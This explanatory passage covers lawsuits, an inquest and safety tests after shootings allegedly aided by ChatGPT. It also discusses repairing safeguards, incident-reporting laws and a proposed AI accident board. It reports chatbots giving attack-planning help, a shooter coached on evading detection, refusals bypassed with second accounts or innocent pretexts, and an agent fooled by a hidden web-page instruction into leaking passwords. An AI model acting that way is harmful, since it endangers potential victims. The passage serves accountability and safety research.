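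Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of one of the men killed, presumably Joshi, told a federal court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense. The amendment protects a lot of dangerous information, including much of the content of chemistry textbooks and crime novels. If it protects ChatGPT's replies in the same way, a judge could reject claims about those replies without deciding whether they helped Ikner.

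This protection has limits. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let relatives of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that argument, that it intended to help criminals, and OpenAI denies any such intent. The widow may do better by arguing that her case is about how OpenAI designed ChatGPT. Conway wasn't prepared to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at that early stage of *Garcia*, although other judges don't have to follow her.

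When judges consider a motion to dismiss, they generally assume that the facts in the complaint are true. A ruling against OpenAI on such a motion would therefore let the victims continue their lawsuit without deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to the shooting.

### The Tumbler Ridge suits

Families of the victims filed seven suits in federal court in California in April 2026. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that another 30 followed in September from people including teachers and students at the school. British Columbia has since brought its own claim. The defendants are OpenAI and Sam Altman. Altman isn't liable merely because he runs the company, so the plaintiffs need evidence of his own part in its decisions.

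The Canadian Press describes the claims by the province, survivors and witnesses as negligence claims. The next table sorts the main published allegations by the legal theory they seem to fit best, which may not match the headings in every complaint.

| Theory | What the plaintiffs allege | What they would still have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn | OpenAI's leaders overruled staff who wanted to tell the police in June 2025 | OpenAI had a duty to report, and a report would probably have prevented the attack |
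| Failure to enforce the ban | OpenAI let the shooter return with a second account | She probably wouldn't have attacked without that account |
| Defective design | ChatGPT wrote violent stories for her and coached her on avoiding detection | A safer design would probably have prevented the attack |

The claim about a warning has the strongest evidence that OpenAI saw a danger, because the company had flagged and banned the account. Causation may be the hardest part to prove. If a referral had only the hypothetical 20 percent chance of preventing the attack, the families would lose under the more-likely-than-not test. A provider could in principle ignore many such warnings without being liable for any of the attacks, even if reporting them all would have saved lives. Some US courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery after a doctor's mistake, but they have mostly limited this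 rule to medical cases.

OpenAI wants courts in British Columbia to hear the Tumbler Ridge suits. *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (MLex, 2026) reports the company's argument that much of the evidence about causation is in the province, including from police officers, mental-health providers and school officials whom a California court cannot compel to testify. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) adds that OpenAI considers local jurors best suited to decide questions about gun regulation and mental-health treatment there.

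OpenAI is right that much of the evidence on what a referral would have achieved is in Canada. But the evidence about what its staff knew, and why its leaders decided as they did, is mostly in California. Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering, and people hurt by a product in British Columbia normally have to prove negligence. These rules also give OpenAI an incentive to prefer Canada and the victims' lawyers an incentive to prefer the United States.

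The September suits followed a failed attempt at mediation. Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away and called this inexcusable and disgraceful, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). A mediated agreement might have compensated people sooner, but mediation is usually confidential, so the public would probably have learned less about the shooter's conversations.

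### The coroner's inquest

An inquest can examine the AI's part, but it can't find OpenAI or anyone else legally responsible. British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, has ordered one into the nine deaths at Tumbler Ridge, including the shooter's. A jury of five to seven people will hear witnesses in public, establish the facts and make non-binding recommendations for preventing similar deaths.

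JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* reports that the inquest will consider how AI figured in the events before the attack, how the shooter got the weapons, whether government systems failed, and mental-health care in remote areas. Baidwan, the chief coroner, said that it should "identify any systemic or procedural issues". The jury can therefore examine both OpenAI's decision not to call the police and what the police would have done with a call, without the incentive each side in a lawsuit has to exaggerate the other's part.

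The inquest doesn't have to wait for the police investigation, and Baidwan has exempted it from the province's backlog. JURIST's report gives no date for the hearings. In September, OpenAI still described Canada's examination of Canadian institutions as "ongoing".

The jury may have trouble getting OpenAI's internal records. A coroner in British Columbia can summon local police and doctors, but probably can't force employees in San Francisco to testify. OpenAI has the opposite complaint about the California court. Unless OpenAI cooperates or the California court releases its records, the jury could have good evidence about everyone except the company.

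### What each proceeding can bring to light

The table shows the reported state of each case in early December 2026 and the evidence it could add.

| Proceeding | Where it stands | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ikner's murder trial | Set for June 2027 | The chat log and the timeline, tested by cross-examination |
| Florida's criminal investigation | Open, no charges reported | OpenAI's policies and what its staff knew |
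| Florida's civil suit | Request for an emergency order apparently undecided | Internal records about safeguards |
| FSU victims' suits | No reported ruling on OpenAI's motion to dismiss | Internal records and expert evidence on cause |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | Still in California, with OpenAI seeking dismissal | The June 2025 debate and the full chat logs |
| Tumbler Ridge inquest | Ordered, no findings reported | How the police, health services and OpenAI each acted |

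Like Schaefer's case, Ikner's could end without anyone deciding how much ChatGPT helped. But his lawyers might cite ChatGPT's influence to seek a lighter sentence, which would give them a reason to present its replies more fully.

Civil suits offer the best way to find out what happened inside OpenAI. In discovery, the victims' lawyers can demand emails, test results and safety reviews, and question employees under oath. They could learn whether the investigators urged OpenAI to call the police, and what reasons its leaders gave at the time. Moving the suits to British Columbia would probably limit discovery, because a party there can normally question only one representative of a company before trial. A California judge could partly make up for this by requiring OpenAI to promise to produce its records as a condition of the move.

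Most of the evidence the parties exchange stays private unless someone files it in court, and most lawsuits settle. The publisher in *Rice* settled before trial, and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* in January 2026, so no jury decided what the manual or the chatbot had contributed. A government can ask for disclosure as well as money when it settles. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with tobacco companies made them open millions of internal documents to the public, and British Columbia could seek something similar from OpenAI.

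Florida's criminal investigation could also produce public evidence without a trial. The state's public records law generally keeps investigators' files confidential only while a case is active, so journalists may be able to get some of OpenAI's policies if Uthmeier closes his inquiry without charges. OpenAI could still try to withhold parts as trade secrets.

Until then, most of the public evidence will be excerpts that lawyers chose for court filings. A judge or an inquest jury can ask for the rest of the messages, but a newspaper reader usually can't.

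## How do findings change safeguards, and do the changes hold?

The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge may take years, but a provider can change its chatbot within days of an attack. The provider may fix the wrong thing if it hasn't yet worked out what failed.

### From an incident to a repair

A provider that learns of an attack should first preserve the chat log, the hidden instructions, any saved memories, its classifiers' scores and its reviewers' notes. It should also keep a working copy of the model. If only a newer model is available when someone tests a repair, nobody can tell whether the repair or the newer model explains any improvement in the answers.

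Next, the provider has to find out which safeguard failed. The chatbot may have answered a question it should have refused, or a classifier may have missed the conversation. A reviewer may have misjudged it, a banned user may have come back, or the provider may have seen the danger and not told the police. The provider then fixes the problem, tests the fix on the original conversations and on harmless ones that look similar, and publishes what it found.

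If the chatbot should have refused, the provider still has to find the layer that let the question through. Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) separates the safety trained into a model from the filters and instructions a company adds when it releases a product. Its audit tests each company's model through the developer interface and the public chat window, then compares the results to measure how much safety the public version adds. A filter added only to the chat window may not protect apps that other developers have built on the same model. Investigators who put a suspect's questions to the model through the developer interface could also get answers the suspect would never have seen.

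### Five safeguards at Tumbler Ridge

Several safeguards reportedly failed before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and each needs a different fix. Some of the failures in the table are still only allegations in the lawsuits.

| Safeguard | What reportedly happened | Repair that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | ChatGPT wrote violent stories for the shooter and gave her advice | Train the model to take the whole conversation into account |
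| Detection | OpenAI's systems flagged her first account, but the company found the second only after the attack | Look for signs of a returning user, such as a mention of an earlier ban |
| Human review | Specialists wanted to tell the police, and leaders overruled them | Record the reasons and have someone independent check them |
| Ban enforcement | She opened a new account | Compare new accounts with those of dangerous banned users |
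| Referral | OpenAI told nobody outside the company | Require less evidence that an attack is imminent |

Better refusals wouldn't have led OpenAI to call the police in June 2025. The looser referral criteria it has since adopted wouldn't have helped with the second account, because no reviewer was looking at it. A provider that fixes only the most publicized failure can therefore leave the others unfixed.

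Each repair also has a drawback. If OpenAI blocked every new account opened on a banned user's laptop, it would also block siblings who share the laptop. OpenAI has promised to "prioritize identifying the highest risk offenders" among people who evade its safeguards, according to Security Management. That priority is sensible because very few people get banned for describing a mass shooting, so a reviewer could check each possible match by hand. Doing the same for spammers would waste the reviewer's time.

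A provider can most easily fit a fix too closely to one case when it changes what its model refuses. Suppose OpenAI made ChatGPT end any conversation that mentions both a school and a gun. This rule would probably have cut off some of the shooter's conversations, but it would also cut off a teacher preparing a lockdown drill, a student writing about gun laws and a parent whose child is afraid to go to school. It would still miss an attacker with a knife, like the boy in Pirkkala.

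The next table uses invented numbers to compare this rule with two other repairs. All three stop the original conversation, so a provider that tested only on that conversation would see no difference between them.

| Repair | Original conversation | 100 other dangerous conversations | 1,000 harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| End any chat that mentions a school and a gun | Stopped | 30 stopped | 400 stopped |
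| Judge the conversation as a whole | Stopped | 70 stopped | 40 stopped |
| Judge it together with the user's earlier chats | Stopped | 80 stopped | 60 stopped |

If people have 10,000 harmless conversations of this kind a day, the rule about schools and guns would stop 4,000 of them. Judging each conversation as a whole would stop 400 and catch more than twice as many dangerous ones as the rule does. Adding the user's earlier chats would catch another 10 of every 100 dangerous conversations, but stop 200 more harmless ones a day. That seems worth it if ChatGPT declines and the user can explain or move on, but probably not if the user loses their account.

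The 100 dangerous conversations in the test have to be new to the model. If engineers used them to build the fix, a good score shows only that the model learned those examples. Threat-assessment specialists could write new ones based on cases that never became public.

A provider's changes to its safeguards don't affect people who use another model. In April 2026, researchers showed members of Congress that models with their built-in refusals removed answered a request that an ordinary model refused, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026).

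### How many refusals are enough?

A chatbot can refuse a question once and answer it the next time, so a single refusal after a repair is weak evidence. If the chatbot answers a dangerous question with probability f, and each attempt is independent, the chance of n refusals in a row is:

(1 − f)ⁿ

A chatbot that wrongly answers 14 percent of the time would still refuse 20 times in a row about one time in twenty, so a provider that gets 20 refusals in 20 attempts may not have fixed the problem. To rule out a failure rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, the provider would need about 300 attempts without a failure.

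Even a fairly low failure rate is a problem if the user can keep trying. If a safeguard fails 5 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one answer. In practice, users can learn from a refusal how to change the question, which raises the chance. A provider can lower it by cutting off an account after several refusals, but only if it can recognise the same person in a new account.

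### Ten chatbots in late 2025

The public learns mostly from outside tests whether fixes to safeguards work. In November and December 2025, researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

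Each scenario had four messages. Two suggested that the user might have violence in mind, and two asked for practical help. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that the researchers ran each scenario twice on each chatbot and collected 720 responses. That is 72 per chatbot, which fits two requests for help in each of 18 scenarios, with every scenario run twice.

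A response counted as assistance if it contained actionable information that could support a violent aim, as a refusal if the chatbot declined, and otherwise as not actionable. On average, the chatbots assisted in about 75 percent of responses and discouraged violence in 12 percent. Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97 percent. ChatGPT assisted in 61 percent, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Claude did best, assisting in 31 percent and refusing in 68 percent, or 49 of its 72 responses.

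Claude also discouraged violence in 76 percent of its responses, so the other nine chatbots averaged only about 5 percent. Claude's refusal rate was lower than 76 percent. If both figures cover the same 72 responses, Claude must have discouraged the user but still helped in a few of them. A fix that only adds warnings could produce more responses like these.

"Assisted" covers a wide range of answers. According to Voronoi, a data graphics site, it could mean a reference to a weapon or guidance about a location, and not always full instructions. Since anyone can find a map of a school, the test measured how often the chatbots complied rather than how much their answers would help an attacker. Still, the safeguards have failed if a chatbot gives a map to someone who has just shown an interest in school shooters, even if the map adds nothing.

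Each chatbot gave only 72 responses, so chance also affects the scores noticeably. If the responses were independent, ChatGPT's 61 percent would have a margin of error of about 11 points. They weren't independent, because four came from each scenario, so the true margin is probably wider. The test clearly separates Perplexity from Claude, but if a later version of ChatGPT scored 55 percent, the test couldn't show whether it had improved.

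OpenAI called the test's methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model. Google said the test had used an older model that no longer powered Gemini, and Meta said it had fixed the problem. Google may be right, but people were using the older model when the researchers tested it. Outside tests are nearly always out of date by the time anyone reads them, so companies can always give this answer unless someone repeats the test.

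### Twenty minutes in April 2026

By April 2026, OpenAI had promised improvements after Tumbler Ridge and said it had strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards. On April 14, a Mother Jones reporter opened a free account and posed as someone preparing for a mass shooting. ChatGPT became cautious after an early hint and stayed cautious. He then took about a minute to open a second account and began again in much the same way.

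This time ChatGPT gave him extensive advice on weapons and tactics in a conversation of about 20 minutes. He never said outright that he planned to kill anyone, but it also encouraged him even as his hints became very plain. Towards the end it began to refuse. He got around one refusal by giving an innocent reason for his question, but after that it mostly kept refusing.

The difference between the two accounts illustrates chance variation. A tester who had stopped after the first account would have reported that the safeguards worked, but one conversation can't show how often they fail. The reporter also began in voice mode, which may use a different model or different filters from typed chats.

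A threat-assessment specialist with decades of experience reviewed the whole exchange and called the results "very disturbing". He said that young mass shooters are often ambivalent about carrying out an attack, and that ChatGPT's replies did not address this ambivalence. Someone with such doubts needs to be asked what is wrong and encouraged to tell an adult. ChatGPT's later replies, which repeated general safety advice, would count as refusals in most tests, but he thought such language would not be effective. Providers should therefore assess what refusals offer the user as well as count them.

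Mother Jones asked OpenAI whether its automated system had flagged the account and, if so, what happened next. OpenAI declined to answer. The test is therefore good evidence of a failure to refuse, but it can't show whether detection, review or referral had improved, and those were the main subjects of OpenAI's promises to Canada. The reporter's second account didn't test ban enforcement either, because he didn't say that OpenAI had banned the first one. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its conclusions call for some caution, though OpenAI could have used its own logs to correct any misquotation.

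### A government test with more persistence

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran a covert test the same spring. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), staff chose the four most-used AI platforms, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid.

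All four produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The staff checked this information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, who also advised on which parts they could check safely. The experts included a bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

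In every case the requests triggered the platform's safeguards, which included refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but GAO's staff got past them with common techniques. GAO tested what a persistent person can get from a chatbot in a day. This is a harder test than the one by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which measured what a chatbot gives someone who simply asks. Claude's results suggest that a chatbot could do well on the easier test and still fail the harder one.

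The safeguards were triggered each time, so the providers had a chance to notice the testers. A refusal that the user bypasses an hour later may not prevent much, but a series of refusals is a strong reason for a human to look at the account. GAO's summary counts refusals, removals and suspensions together, so it doesn't show which platforms suspended anyone.

According to GAO, the information "wasn't new", but the platforms put it together within hours instead of weeks or months. If that is right, they save a lot of time. But GAO measured only how long the work took with the platforms, because it didn't have a second team make the same plans with a search engine. No one carried out the plans, either, and a bomb that looks workable to an expert can still fail when a novice builds it.

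GAO identified the results only by letters. Even with the platforms named, the results couldn't have supported a ranking, because GAO tested each platform only once and used two different tasks. The four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the spring. GAO finished its report on October 16, 2026 and released it on November 18, and the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee is now preparing hearings, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*.

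### Comparing before and after

These tests used different questions, scoring and amounts of effort, so nobody can compare them to see whether safeguards improved between December 2025 and April 2026. To check a repair, a tester has to ask the old and new versions the same questions, many times each.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate says it has done something like this. *Center for Countering Digital Hate Tells New York City Council* (2026) reports that its chief executive told council members in October 2026 that the group's tests found worse results for a new model OpenAI had called safer. He seems to have meant a 2025 comparison on suicide, eating disorders and drug use, in which GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers to 120 questions and the older GPT-4o gave 52. That isn't evidence about violence, and the difference of 11 answers could be partly chance. But it is the right kind of comparison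 and a good reason not to assume that newer models are safer.

If a tester publishes all the questions, the company can fix its system's responses to those questions and little else, which makes the next comparison harder. Testers would do better to publish some questions as examples and keep the rest for later tests.

Memory also complicates testing, because earlier chats in a reused ChatGPT account may change the answers to later questions. A new account avoids this but lacks the long history of a user like Phoenix Ikner. Months of friendly conversation might make a chatbot more willing to answer, or might give it more warning signs. Only the provider can properly test which happens, by running the repaired model with the attacker's saved memories.

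More recent results are not very reassuring. In October 2026, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism, which helps online platforms deal with terrorist content. But most people use only a few popular models, so the share of users whose model failed may be different.

Most of these tests focus on the information chatbots give. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes a new Christchurch Call Foundation benchmark that tests 11 chatbots for the risk of radicalising a user who brings them a grievance. A provider that fixed only its chatbot's answers about weapons could still score badly on this benchmark while doing well on the other tests.

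### Who has to be told?

Companies can choose whether to answer a reporter's questions, but some laws now require them to report serious incidents to a government. The table lists the main rules for the most powerful AI models.

| Rule | Applies from | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
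| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | August 2025 | A "serious incident" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California's SB 53 would almost certainly not cover a shooting planned with a chatbot. The law covers the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, if someone is killed or injured as a result, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight.

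The toll at Tumbler Ridge was below SB 53's threshold, but a higher toll wouldn't have brought the attack under the law, because a person with guns carried it out. The car bombs in GAO's test would probably fall outside the law too, since ordinary explosives aren't among the weapons it lists. SB 53 also excludes information that was publicly available in much the same form from another source, so for the purposes of this law, California has in effect accepted OpenAI's usual argument about public information.

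New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act to follow California's definitions closely, so the shorter deadline won't bring in shootings either.

The European rule is much broader. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and an incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health. Under the code of practice, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to health, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. The first report can be short, with updates to follow and a final report within 60 days of the incident being resolved. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused.

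A shooting in Europe planned with ChatGPT could well count as a reportable incident, although the dispute would be over the word "indirectly", since OpenAI could say that the attacker made his own decision and had other sources. The code partly answers this by requiring a provider to report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model contributed to the harm. Waiting for an estimate of uplift would defeat the purpose, because the estimate may take months and never be precise. A better rule of thumb would be to report whenever the log shows that the model gave usable help related to the attack. The stabbing in Pirkkala happened three months before the reporting duty began. A similar attack today might have to be reported within 15 days, but it is unclear whether a European report is due when the attack happens in Canada.

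None of these laws imposes a general requirement to report near misses. Mother Jones relays a Wall Street Journal report about a Texas teenager who spent hours with ChatGPT imagining an attack on his school. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities, and the company knows of no violence by him since. Other providers could learn a lot about detection from such a case, but the public heard of it only because the Journal found out.

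### Databases made from news reports

Researchers studying incidents across companies mostly have to use public databases. People submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and editors group those about the same event under one entry. The OECD's monitor uses software to find and classify news reports. It can cover many more events, but it makes mistakes that an editor might catch, as in its entry on Maven.

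Both databases are useful for finding cases and for preserving statements that might otherwise disappear, as the AI Incident Database did with OpenAI's statement on the Las Vegas explosion. They are much less useful for learning which safeguard failed, because reporters rarely have the log. The number of entries can't show whether AI-assisted crime is growing, since it also rises when reporters become more interested in AI. If a provider detects a planned attack early and the police prevent it quietly, it may never appear in either database.

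*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes standard records for incidents that involve agents, and divides the possible causes into factors in the system, the context and the agent's processing of the task. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction on a web page, and an agent that reads the page sends its user's passwords to the attacker. The hidden instruction is part of the context, poor training against such instructions is a factor in the system, and treating the attacker's text as a request from the user is an error in processing.

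To tell these apart, an investigator needs the agent's activity log, documentation of the model and its settings, and details of the tools it could use. Ezell and colleagues want developers and the companies that deploy agents to keep this information and give it to investigators on request. They point out that existing databases, which rely on public information, leave out sensitive records such as browsing history and the agent's written reasoning. Investigators need to interpret the written reasoning with care, because a model's account of why it did something may not match what led to the action.

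If Anthropic had recorded human approvals, rejections and tool calls in an agreed format during GTG-1002, it could have given an outside investigator records to check instead of a percentage. Such records raise the same privacy concerns as keeping chats for a long time, so it would make sense to keep the full records only briefly unless there is an incident.

### An accident board for AI

Even good records don't help much if only the provider can see them. In 2017, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and others have since made similar proposals for AI.

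The NTSB investigates air crashes but doesn't regulate airlines or punish anyone. It can demand evidence, and it lets the manufacturer and the airline contribute technical experts but not lawyers. It then publishes a probable cause and recommendations. People who sue for damages over a crash can use the underlying facts as evidence but not the board's report, which gives companies less reason to hide mistakes from the board.

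Such a board could fill a gap at Tumbler Ridge, where the coroner's jury and the California court may each lack evidence held in the other country. Under the international rules for air crashes, the country where the crash happened normally leads the investigation, and the country where the aircraft was built takes part. On that model, Canada would lead, American investigators would join, and OpenAI would supply experts.

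The comparison with air crashes is imperfect because crashes are rare and obvious, whereas people misuse chatbots every day and nobody may notice. A board would have to choose a few cases, such as those with deaths or a new kind of failure. More seriously, the NTSB hands the lead to the FBI when a crash looks like a deliberate crime. Most attacks in which people have used chatbots are deliberate crimes, so an AI board that followed the same rule would lose the lead in most of them. It would need a law that lets it examine the provider's safeguards while the police investigate the attacker.

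An AI board would also need the power to demand records. In 2022 the US government created a similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, to study major computer intrusions. It produced some useful reports, including one critical of Microsoft, but it depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The government dismissed its members in January 2025, so an AI board should have a legal basis that makes it hard to abolish.

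### What should become public?

Companies have some good reasons for confidentiality. An exact account of how someone got past a safeguard could help the next attacker, and a chat log contains private information about the user and other people. A company that expects every admission to appear in a lawsuit may also investigate less thoroughly. California exempts its incident reports from public records requests for reasons like these, and from 2027 it will publish only an anonymised annual summary.

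Too much secrecy means that other providers repeat the same mistake and nobody can check whether a repair worked. Most of what the public needs to know is safe to publish. Without publishing the user's questions, a provider could say which safeguard failed, how many accounts were affected, when it made the repair, and how well the repair handled dangerous conversations and harmless ones that resemble them. Other providers and an independent investigator could receive more, including the questions.

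GAO's way of reporting is worth copying in part. It redacted the dangerous details and shared its findings with the companies on request. It also withheld which platform produced which result, so people couldn't rank the platforms from single attempts. That was a good reason for withholding this here, but it would be a poor one after a larger test, because the results would give users and legislators reliable evidence about which company's safeguards were weakest.

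Software security has a workable compromise on when to publish flaws. Researchers often report a flaw to the company privately and give it 90 days to fix it before they publish. AI providers could follow the same schedule after an attack, with extensions for difficult fixes. Models can't always be fixed as cleanly as programs, so some failures would become public before they were fully fixed. Users would at least know about them, and the company would have to explain why the fix was taking so long.
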